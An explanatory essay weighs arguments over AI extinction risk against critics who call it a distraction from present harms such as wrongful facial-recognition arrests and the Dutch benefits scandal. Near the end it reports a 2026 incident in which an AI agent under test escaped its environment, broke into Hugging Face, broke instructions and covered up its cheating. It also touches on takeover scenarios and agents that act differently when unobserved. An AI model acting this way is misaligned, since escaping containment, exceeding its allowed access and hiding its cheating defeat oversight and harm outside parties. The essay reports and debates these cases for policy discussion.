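The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, puts the argument in its simplest form in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The worse a possible failure would be, he argues, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He wants this rule to have a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that scientists and journalists have no excuse for forgetting it.

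Price borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that people already set their standards of proof by how bad it would be to be wrong. Emergency room doctors treat patients as possible heart attack cases even though many turn out to be fine, because a missed heart attack can kill. Criminal courts demand strong proof and so let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

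His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Seals called O-rings in the booster rockets had failed after a very cold night. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned managers that the seals could cause a catastrophe. On the day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours against flying in freezing weather. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, one of them asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and the managers then overruled their engineers.

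NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed to keep catastrophic failures to no more than 1 in 100,000 launches. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the inquiry put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

Price admits that the comparison with AI is loose. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the part that failed, but nobody has yet built the kind of AI that worries people most. NASA also had a procedure for hearing its engineers, even if it worked badly, while Price wrote that AI had no institution to do this. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* were also right, so the case shows the harm that ignoring a good warning can do, but not how often alarmed experts are correct.

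### What the estimates imply for eight billion people

Price offers the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that threatens the whole species. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year, or about one in every 10 million flights.

People who work on AI often give figures far above that, such as Hubinger's of more than 10 per cent. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2022, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3 per cent, and a quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, so an estimate of 5 to 10 per cent is on the high side for that group but not extreme. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting other events, said 0.38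 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report these results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, although they think governments should disregard them.

The table multiplies each probability by a world population of eight billion.

| Figure | Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Multiple of the aviation figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price's aviation benchmark | 1 in 10 million | 800 | 1 |
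| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | about 30 million | 38,000 |
| Median AI expert, 2022 | 3% | 240 million | 300,000 |
| Lower stated estimate | 5% | 400 million | 500,000 |
| Higher stated estimate | 10% | 800 million | 1,000,000 |

All the extinction estimates are opinions, because there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count the way investigators count plane crashes. A 5 per cent estimate means one chance in 20 that everybody dies, so the resulting figure of 400 million expected deaths is not a prediction. The last column is rougher still, because the aviation figure applies to a single flight that passengers choose to board, while the AI estimates cover decades and people who never agreed to take the risk.

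Expected losses are mainly useful for comparing precautions. Suppose that a safety measure would remove one hundredth of the risk. It would save 4 million expected lives if the risk is 5 per cent, about 300,000 at the superforecasters' median, and only 8 at the aviation benchmark. A government that believed the 5 per cent figure should pay almost anything for the measure, while one that believed the aviation benchmark should probably spend the money on hospitals. The figure of one hundredth is also a guess, because nobody has measured how well such precautions work.

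Price wrote his essay largely as a reply to *Nature*, whose editors had urged people in 2023 to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He and Matthew Connelly had already replied in a letter published in the journal, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (Price and Connelly, 2023). In the essay he says he is not taking a side on how large the risk is. He objects that the editors dismissed it without the expertise or near-certainty needed to do so. He argues that sceptics carry the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly ignoring the danger would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it. He thinks even sceptics who are experts in AI should ask how likely they are to be mistaken.

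This is a good answer to anyone who says that extinction deserves no attention, but a weaker one to those who say it already gets too much. The reason is that the principle covers when people may ignore a danger, but not how much they should spend on it or which measures they should take.

### Why its advocates will not wait for better evidence

Airlines can learn from a crash and make the next flight safer. If Bostrom was right in 2003 that nobody could correct a mistake in a superintelligence's goals, people would have no such chance with runaway AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, make the same point about the response to superintelligence, which humanity would probably have only one chance to get right. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter that called for a pause.)

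A small calculation shows what might be lost by waiting. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent and precautions would halve it, but only if they were in place before the first dangerous system. Suppose also that there is a 60 per cent chance that clear evidence would arrive in time to set them up. People who wait then give up 40 per cent of the expected benefit, which is 1 percentage point of risk or 80 million expected deaths. In return, they avoid paying for precautions that may be unnecessary. Waiting looks better if the precautions are very expensive or hard to reverse, or if the evidence is almost certain to come early.

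Some sceptics expect plenty of opportunities to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building an all-powerful doomsday computer in the first place. Other critics point out that a superintelligence would still depend on people for electricity and computer chips until somebody automated the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could intervene once such a machine exists, because they expect it to have decisive capability. Many sceptics deny that it would. If later intervention is doubtful, people have to act before the machine is built, and somebody must have the authority to stop a dangerous project.

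Creating that authority takes time. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. An inspectorate for advanced AI would need trained staff, legal powers and some agreement about what to inspect. If AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days, as Bostrom once suggested, governments would have to set up the inspectorate before they knew whether they needed it. Price adds that until such institutions exist, other respected bodies, such as scientific academies and journals, share the responsibility for weighing warnings properly.

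### Pascal's mugging

If a big enough loss can make up for a low probability, a frightening enough story could seem to justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a short dialogue that Bostrom published in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with something worth far more. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however low a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can raise the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

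Price accepts that this worry is reasonable, and that in practice people have to judge whether those raising an alarm know what they are talking about. But he thinks the worry barely applies to AI at present, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny.

Counting only people alive today also limits the problem. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 0.008 lives, which would justify very little. The mugging becomes a difficulty when advocates count everyone who might ever be born. If there could be a quadrillion future people, the same chance means an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and assuming a larger future population can make that loss as large as anyone likes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this way of thinking to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe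 in God. They say it strongly influences the AI safety community.

A 1 per cent risk to people alive today would be enough to make acting early a priority, even without counting those future people. But this argument works only if there is reason to think that figures like 1 per cent are meaningful.

### Can anybody estimate the chance of extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody can estimate the probability of extinction by AI well enough for public policy. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count, so forecasters have tried comparisons such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these are no help in judging whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. Scientists can estimate the danger from huge asteroid impacts, which nobody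 has ever seen, because they have records of thousands of small impacts and a physical model that relates size to frequency. There is no comparable model of technical progress or of how governments will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters.

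A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who is equally good except that she never gives a probability below 1 per cent. The second exaggerates all very rare dangers, some by a factor of thousands. Yet on one standard scoring rule it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that the first was better, and on another around a trillion. Superforecasters who have done well on elections and wars could therefore be badly wrong about extinction without anyone being able to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates of extinction risk are too high, partly because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

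Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that stops companies from releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, owes those companies and their users a better justification than a guess. They don't object to academic forecasting, or to forecasts of nearer events such as AI's effects on jobs.

Price answers a similar objection by pointing out that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. The *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on. When a choice is unavoidable, anyone who chooses to do nothing is also relying on a guess. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that their own claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk is a forecast about an unprecedented future. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader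 asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

The criticism seriously weakens the table of expected deaths, and no treasury should set a budget by multiplying eight billion by 5 per cent. It weakens Price's principle less, because the principle doesn't require an exact figure. Ignoring the danger safely would require confidence that its probability was extremely low, which nobody can have if the probability can't be estimated.

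Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can prove an alien invasion is extremely unlikely either, yet governments sensibly don't plan for one. Price thinks AI is different because leading AI scientists are worried about it. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that these scientists know anything special about extinction. Both sides have a point. People who build AI systems are well placed to judge whether the systems could acquire unintended goals and whether tests would reveal them, but they are much less qualified to judge whether a machine could defeat humanity.

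The two sides also apply different standards of proof. Price worries about missing a real danger, as an emergency doctor would, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry about restricting people's freedom without good reason, as a judge would. The right standard depends on the measure. A duty to report accidents restricts people very little, so modest evidence can justify it, but a ban on open models needs much more evidence.

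### Catastrophe without a superintelligence

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes the argument's assumption so far that runaway AI and present harms are separate problems. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence such as the paperclip maximiser causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

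She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated content has made it hard to agree on basic facts, and insecure household devices give attackers a way into essential systems. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, people who no longer trust the authorities riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In this scenario, no single AI system takes over or needs a goal as strange as making paperclips.

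Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how a local outbreak of COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers should look for warning signs and test the idea with simulations.

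Her scenario shows how an accumulative catastrophe could happen but not how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about unprecedented events apply to it as much as to a machine takeover. If she is right, though, people who work on disinformation or surveillance are also reducing existential risk, and the choice between present and future harms is partly a false one. But many present harms will never contribute to a collapse. A hiring system that rejects qualified applicants because of their race wrongs them even if civilisation is safe, and a government that ranked harms by their contribution to extinction would neglect those applicants.

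### Governing both together

Some researchers were calling for cooperation well before the public quarrels of 2023. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that it is a mistake to treat the two sets of concerns as disconnected. Technology is often path dependent, so the decisions people make now can limit their choices later. A government that never learns to inspect the software in its welfare offices, for instance, will have no inspectors to send when a far more capable system arrives. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh think that people who work on privacy or bias could also learn from the other group's experience of forecasting and contingency planning.

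*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) recommends the methods that companies already use to manage risk. It places dangers on a grid by likelihood and impact, with runaway AI as unlikely but extremely severe, and discrimination as almost certain but smaller in total impact. These positions are only illustrative, the paper stresses. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the possibility that its whole business may become unsustainable, and nobody would expect its directors to choose between the two. Recognising a risk doesn't commit anyone to drastic action, since managers can also decide to tolerate it for now.

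The grid makes disagreements easier to see, but it can't settle them. Sætra and Danaher want the response to be proportionate to the risk, and people dispute how large the risk from runaway AI is. They also accept that some critics will refuse to take part, because these critics regard talk of extinction as a political manoeuvre that a shared grid would make respectable.

People worried about runaway AI and people worried about present harms have more common ground in technical research than their public argument suggests. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers on AI safety, selected from about 2,800 found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with unreliable data, such as mislabelled examples and unusual inputs. Only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. Some of the problems matter to both camps, including keeping a system correctable and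 protecting it against deliberate attempts to mislead it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that equating safety with preventing extinction will drive away researchers who don't share that concern and turn sceptics against safety measures in general.

The review's numbers probably understate the work on runaway AI. The search was mainly for peer-reviewed papers, but much of that work appears in company reports, unreviewed papers and forums such as LessWrong, as the review acknowledges. The search terms also included "robust", which would favour papers about unreliable data. The review still shows that a large body of safety research has practical uses today, whatever one believes about superintelligence.

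*Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) uses the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Audits are a natural candidate for such an agreement. An auditor with access to a model can check whether it treats job applicants fairly and whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. Both tests need a legal right of access and an auditor whom the company can't dismiss for an unwelcome finding.

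Incident reporting could also serve both groups. If companies had to report serious failures, regulators would learn about wrongful arrests and fraudulent voice clones as well as AI agents that had evaded their restrictions. Kasirzadeh wants monitoring that looks beyond single incidents to their combined effects, and a shared register of incidents would be a reasonable start.

Sætra and Danaher note that liability compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. It suits present harms better than extinction, which would leave no claimants, courts or company to pay. Liability may still reduce the risk of runaway AI indirectly, if companies that expect to pay for smaller failures install controls that also make a very large one less likely.

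### Where the priorities conflict

Some people conclude from this overlap that nobody needs to plan for a machine takeover. If disasters always involve human failings such as carelessness and poor oversight, measures against those failings should be enough. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

They also admit that the two concerns can compete for resources. A developer worried about discrimination might spend its money on removing biased and abusive material from its training data. A developer worried about runaway AI might consider this ineffective and instead pay for tests of how the model behaves when it can act on its own. Regulators face a similar choice between supervising the few companies with the most capable models and supervising the many small systems that decide who gets a loan or a job.

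The hardest conflict is over how far to centralise control of AI. Kasirzadeh thinks that decisive risks call for central control, with international monitoring and strict rules for the most advanced projects, much like the regime for nuclear weapons. She thinks accumulative risks call for many separate bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find. She proposes combining the two. However, strict central rules could leave advanced AI in the hands of a few companies and governments, and her own 2040 scenario includes the concentration of AI among a few companies as a danger. Open models raise the same problem. Nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release, but openness also lets outside researchers examine a model without its maker's permission.

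Some campaigners think joint governance still concedes too much. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously. But they want the debate to concentrate on holding people accountable for AI, and think extreme positions about superintelligence get in the way of governing AI well.

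## The case that runaway AI distracts from present harms

AlgorithmWatch's complaint is a mild form of the distraction claim, which is that attention to runaway AI reduces the attention, money or law given to present harms. Its proponents can point to people AI systems have already hurt and ask why governments should give scarce time to a machine nobody has built. They don't have to prove that a paperclip maximiser is impossible.

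### Harms already on record

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters because facial-recognition software had matched his old driving-licence photograph to a blurry image of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024 to settle the case. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after such matches, often without basic checks such as confirming an alibi. The true number may be higher, because police don't always disclose that they used the software.

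Dutch tax officials used a risk-scoring algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. Many had to repay sums that ruined them. The software was only part of the cause, since officials also applied rules that punished small paperwork errors very harshly. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

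Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and girls in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

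The people who prepare training data have suffered too. TIME reported in January 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya between $1.32 and $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such material.

The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* takes its main example from the war in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, that Israel's army had used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill. A second system tracked those people to their family homes, where the army bombed them, usually at night. Abraham's sources said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army disputed his account and said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence. The Nation uses the example to argue that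 speculation about out-of-control AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that does exactly what its owners want.

These figures can't sensibly be added together, because the arrests are confirmed cases, the Grok figure is an estimate by campaigners, and a court has yet to rule on what happened to Adam Raine. But none of the cases depends on a machine with goals of its own, and each involves a company or public body that could be held responsible. When Geoffrey Hinton's warnings made the news, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out that experts had already been warning about such harms for many years.

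### Limited attention

A parliamentary committee that spends a week on superintelligence can't spend that week on the algorithms used to detect benefit fraud. In a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, the AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors added that people take cues from one another about what to notice. A subject that catches on can therefore get more attention than anyone would have chosen to give it.

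Several well-known critics make this argument. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said in June 2023 that the science-fiction story distracts from solvable problems that people could start on today. That October, Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that putting hypothetical harms ahead of existing ones diverts money and lawmakers' attention from the existing ones. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in April 2024 that focusing on existential threats only takes attention away from what matters now. She also thought it very unlikely that a superintelligent system wouldn't care about human values, so in her view diverting attention to that threat has almost no benefit.

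The best-known statement of the case is *Nature*'s June 2023 editorial, which concluded that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Price and Connelly (2023) quote and dispute this conclusion in *Nature and the Machines*. The editors contrasted those narratives with serious discussion of "actual risks", and so assumed that existential risks are not actual, which is the point in dispute.

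*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes a more careful argument. Replying to the Center for AI Safety's newly published one-sentence statement on extinction, it argues that a priority must be urgent as well as important. In May 2023 the pandemic was urgent, and so was the imminent threat of nuclear war after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If the signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once. They didn't, which suggests that they thought the danger was further off. This is a good inference about what they believed in 2023, but even a distant danger can require early preparation.

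Even if people's attention is limited, attention to runaway AI doesn't necessarily come at the expense of present harms. People might read about superintelligence when they would otherwise have read about football, and a frightening story might interest them in AI for the first time, including in its role in wrongful arrests. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for TIME, that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction threats, so the two causes needn't compete.

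Warnings of catastrophe don't always attract money either, apparently even when they are widely discussed. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay that is sceptical about extinction by AI, gives pandemics as an example. A report that the World Health Organization and the World Bank convened in 2019 warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, but governments never carried out most of them.

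*Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and others. She argues that if society acts only when a threat also includes the most privileged person in the world, it implies that harm to everyone else didn't matter until then. This is a moral argument about whose danger counts as an emergency, and it would apply even if concern about runaway AI had never diverted time or money from present harms. It works well against anyone who wants to postpone action on present harms, but less well against people who want action on both. They would add that low-wage workers are also among the eight billion people at risk from runaway AI.

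### Who sets the agenda

*Nature*'s editors also complained that talk of doomsday lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks and how to regulate them. The linguist Emily Bender made a similar complaint about the September 2026 coverage, telling *Prospect* that journalists believe people in the industry too readily and ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". *The AI Con*, her book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, discusses both AI's "boosters", who expect it to bring great benefits, and its "doomers". Bender and Hanna treat the two groups as closely related because both assume that the technology is enormously powerful.

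Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, thinks the agenda has also moved towards national security. In a CNN interview reported in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she said that talk of autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry draws attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and corporate power. Governments often make security decisions in private, so this framing can also keep AI policy out of public debate. In MDZ's Spanish-language report *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, Gebru says that politicians rely on company press releases about mathematical breakthroughs when they should be asking mathematicians, and that the time between an announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders keeps getting shorter.

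The timing of the 2026 warnings made some critics suspicious. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points out that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to AI was growing across party lines. Americans were protesting against data centres and supporting bans on AI in classrooms. Without claiming to know what the executives believe, she argues that existential risk is a convenient subject for them either way, since the people who profit from AI are likely to profit from investment in AI safety too.

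Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, blames the campaigners more than the executives. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that a decade of warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. In his view, every announcement that AI will kill everyone persuades investors to "toss in billions more", and the resulting concentration of power is itself very dangerous. He counts the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which he signed, among the campaigners' publicity successes. He also thinks the campaigners' funding may be close to a billion dollars and hasn't produced a working solution to the core problem.

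Marcus describes a sequence of events but doesn't test whether talk of extinction caused the investment. ChatGPT's commercial success also gave investors a reason to spend, and nobody knows how much they would have spent if no one had mentioned extinction. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic describes a more direct route from exaggeration to harm. Overstating what AI can do encourages people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and people who don't know the technology are then more likely to accept a wrong answer. Extinction warnings could contribute to this, but so could ordinary marketing.

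Some executives also make the distraction claim. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions shouldn't crowd out nearer challenges. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called debates about a takeover by superintelligence an absurd use of time. A company that wants to avoid safety rules for its most capable models has reasons to dismiss runaway AI, while a company with a faulty product has reasons to talk about future risks instead. But not all critics think the warnings are cynical. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, believes that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere.

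### Rules for machines that don't exist

Critics who focus on law have a narrower worry, that legislatures will impose only duties that begin when a future system reaches some level of ability, and won't make companies liable for harm their products have already caused. Politicians could then say they had regulated AI, even though a company that sold a faulty product would face no new obligation.

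Whittaker argued in June 2023 that companies and their allies were using a "ghost story" to hijack the question of what regulation needs to solve. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues in Prospect that rules built around a fantasy of the future would overlook who holds power and let governments avoid "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us". Ball reports that Stilgoe thinks the distraction may be unintentional.

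This mechanism is easier to test than the others, because anyone can read a law and see which conduct it covers. But a legislature can pass laws on both advanced models and deepfakes in the same session, and a duty to test a model for dangerous behaviour before release applies to companies now. The critics' case is strongest where a government has used a promise about future systems as a reason for not regulating current ones.

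### Blaming the machine

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. News reports said it had "gone rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who rejected the phrase. Woodward said the agent had a task and cheated to do it.

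Ball uses the episode to show how language can shift responsibility away from people. Mitchell pointed out that the safeguards against hacking were switched off for the test and that engineers had accidentally left the system a route to the internet. "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place," she said. A report that OpenAI then commissioned from an outside organisation described agents acting as "coordinators" and "recruiters" on "workstreams". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed that nobody had similarly described the companies as investigators with professional and ethical standards to meet.

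Gebru had earlier told The Markup that calling language models intelligent, instead of simply describing what they do, allows companies to "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". The writer Richard Seymour, quoted in The Nation, says that ascribing human agency to machines is always a political act because it hides the human purposes behind the technology.

This is the most persuasive of the critics' arguments, and it doesn't depend on showing that runaway AI draws attention away from present harms. A headline about a rogue agent suggests a different culprit from a headline about a company's poor security. But the argument can go too far. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* expresses scepticism about extinction and reports little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, yet it also reports that they broke instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered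 up their cheating. OpenAI can be at fault for poor security while its agents behave in ways that its engineers didn't intend, and that behaviour still needs explaining.

### The ideological critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the priorities of AI companies grew out of a group of older, overlapping ideas that are influential in Silicon Valley. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for these ideas: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, they involve improving human beings through technology, settling space, expecting superhuman AI, reasoning and giving to charity more effectively, and attaching great moral importance to the distant future.

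DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises her paper with Torres on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do a very wide range of tasks) grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while companies use words such as "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. If they are right, a person who cares most about trillions of possible future people has a reason to neglect people alive today, so the distraction is not accidental.

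In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the acronym can help outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths, but both assume AI will largely determine humanity's future and that its descendants can spread across the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, though many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Concern for future people isn't unique to this group either, since most victims of climate change haven't been born yet. Large donors in the movement also divide their money between causes that help people now and causes that may help people later.

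Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, while others will worry more about the climate. This is mostly right when the estimated probability is 5 or 10 per cent, because a risk that high would alarm almost anyone. Philosophical views about future people matter most to those who think extinction is very unlikely, since they have to count a vast future population to rank it above wrongful arrests.

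The history of an idea can't show that it is false, so the link with eugenics doesn't refute the paperclip argument. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises a separate engineering objection that doesn't depend on history: nobody can build a safe system if its uses are undefined. An engineer can test a bridge against the loads it has to carry, but a machine intended for every purpose has no defined set of uses to test. People worried about runaway AI could accept this objection without changing their other views.

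### Companies as maximisers

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that the paperclip maximiser already exists. In a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he began with Elon Musk's variation on the example, an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies behave the same way, pursuing growth and market share while ignoring the damage. He wrote that the strawberry AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. People who work in companies have that ability, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. Chiang concluded that people in Silicon Valley imagine superintelligence as capitalism without restraints.

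If companies are already maximisers, the distraction claim would mean that people fear an imaginary one while real ones design their hiring software and their children's chatbots. Mark O'Connell makes a similar point when he remarks that the technology industry treats human lives as raw material.

Chiang's comparison of companies to the paperclip maximiser is apt as a criticism of companies, but it doesn't remove the worry about machines. Governments can tax a company, fine it or break it up, and its staff can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Bostrom's imagined machine has no staff, and nobody can fine it. If corporations, which fall well short of Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, already cause serious harm pursuing a narrow goal, then a much more capable system built by one of them should worry Chiang's readers more. Chiang could answer that the remedy in both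 cases is to control the companies.

### The argument in premises

Critics usually make the distraction claim in interviews and opinion pieces, which makes it hard to assess. Swoboda and colleagues rewrote it as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: more hype and investment; executives who dominate policy debate while calling for self-regulation; companies that frame public discussion around future risks; and politicians who focus their bills on future AI.
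2. If it has those effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, both empirical, so the dispute is over whether they are true. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would lead to distraction.

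| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money could support work on both |
| Executives dominate policy debate | Partly; many academics and campaigners also take part | Probably not; they already had wealth and power | It could |
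| Companies talk about future risks | Limited evidence | Evidence points to other strategies, such as restricting what staff may disclose | Somewhat, if companies also played down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Recent laws suggest not | California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

On the second premise, they reply that attention and resources given to one cause don't always come at the expense of another. They find the argument "largely unsupported". Uuk's position at the Future of Life Institute is a reason to check the reasoning closely, but not to reject it.

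The analysis shows that many critics assume the alarm about extinction caused what came after it, such as a surge of investment. But several of the replies are weak too. Even if the surge has a simpler explanation, the alarm could still have contributed to it. The political evidence comes largely from California and the Biden administration, whose order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

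Swoboda and colleagues also rely on signs that interest in present harms has held steady or grown. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles a month about such harms before the alarm about runaway AI and 120 afterwards. The alarm displaced 30 articles a month if they would otherwise have published 150, but added ten if they would otherwise have published 110. The rise is consistent with both, so a proper test has to estimate what would have happened without the alarm.

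The four effects also leave out some of the strongest objections, including Whittaker's moral argument and the complaint that people blame machines for what companies did. The omissions are understandable, since Swoboda and colleagues say they set out to reconstruct a common line of thought rather than any one critic's view, but refuting the reconstruction doesn't refute Whittaker or Mitchell.

### A weak claim and a strong one

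Swoboda and colleagues accept that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction. This weak form of the claim is nearly certain to be true, because researchers and ministers have limited time, but it is also true of every other cause. Campaigns against deepfakes take some attention from campaigns against wrongful arrests, and nobody concludes that the deepfake campaigns should stop.

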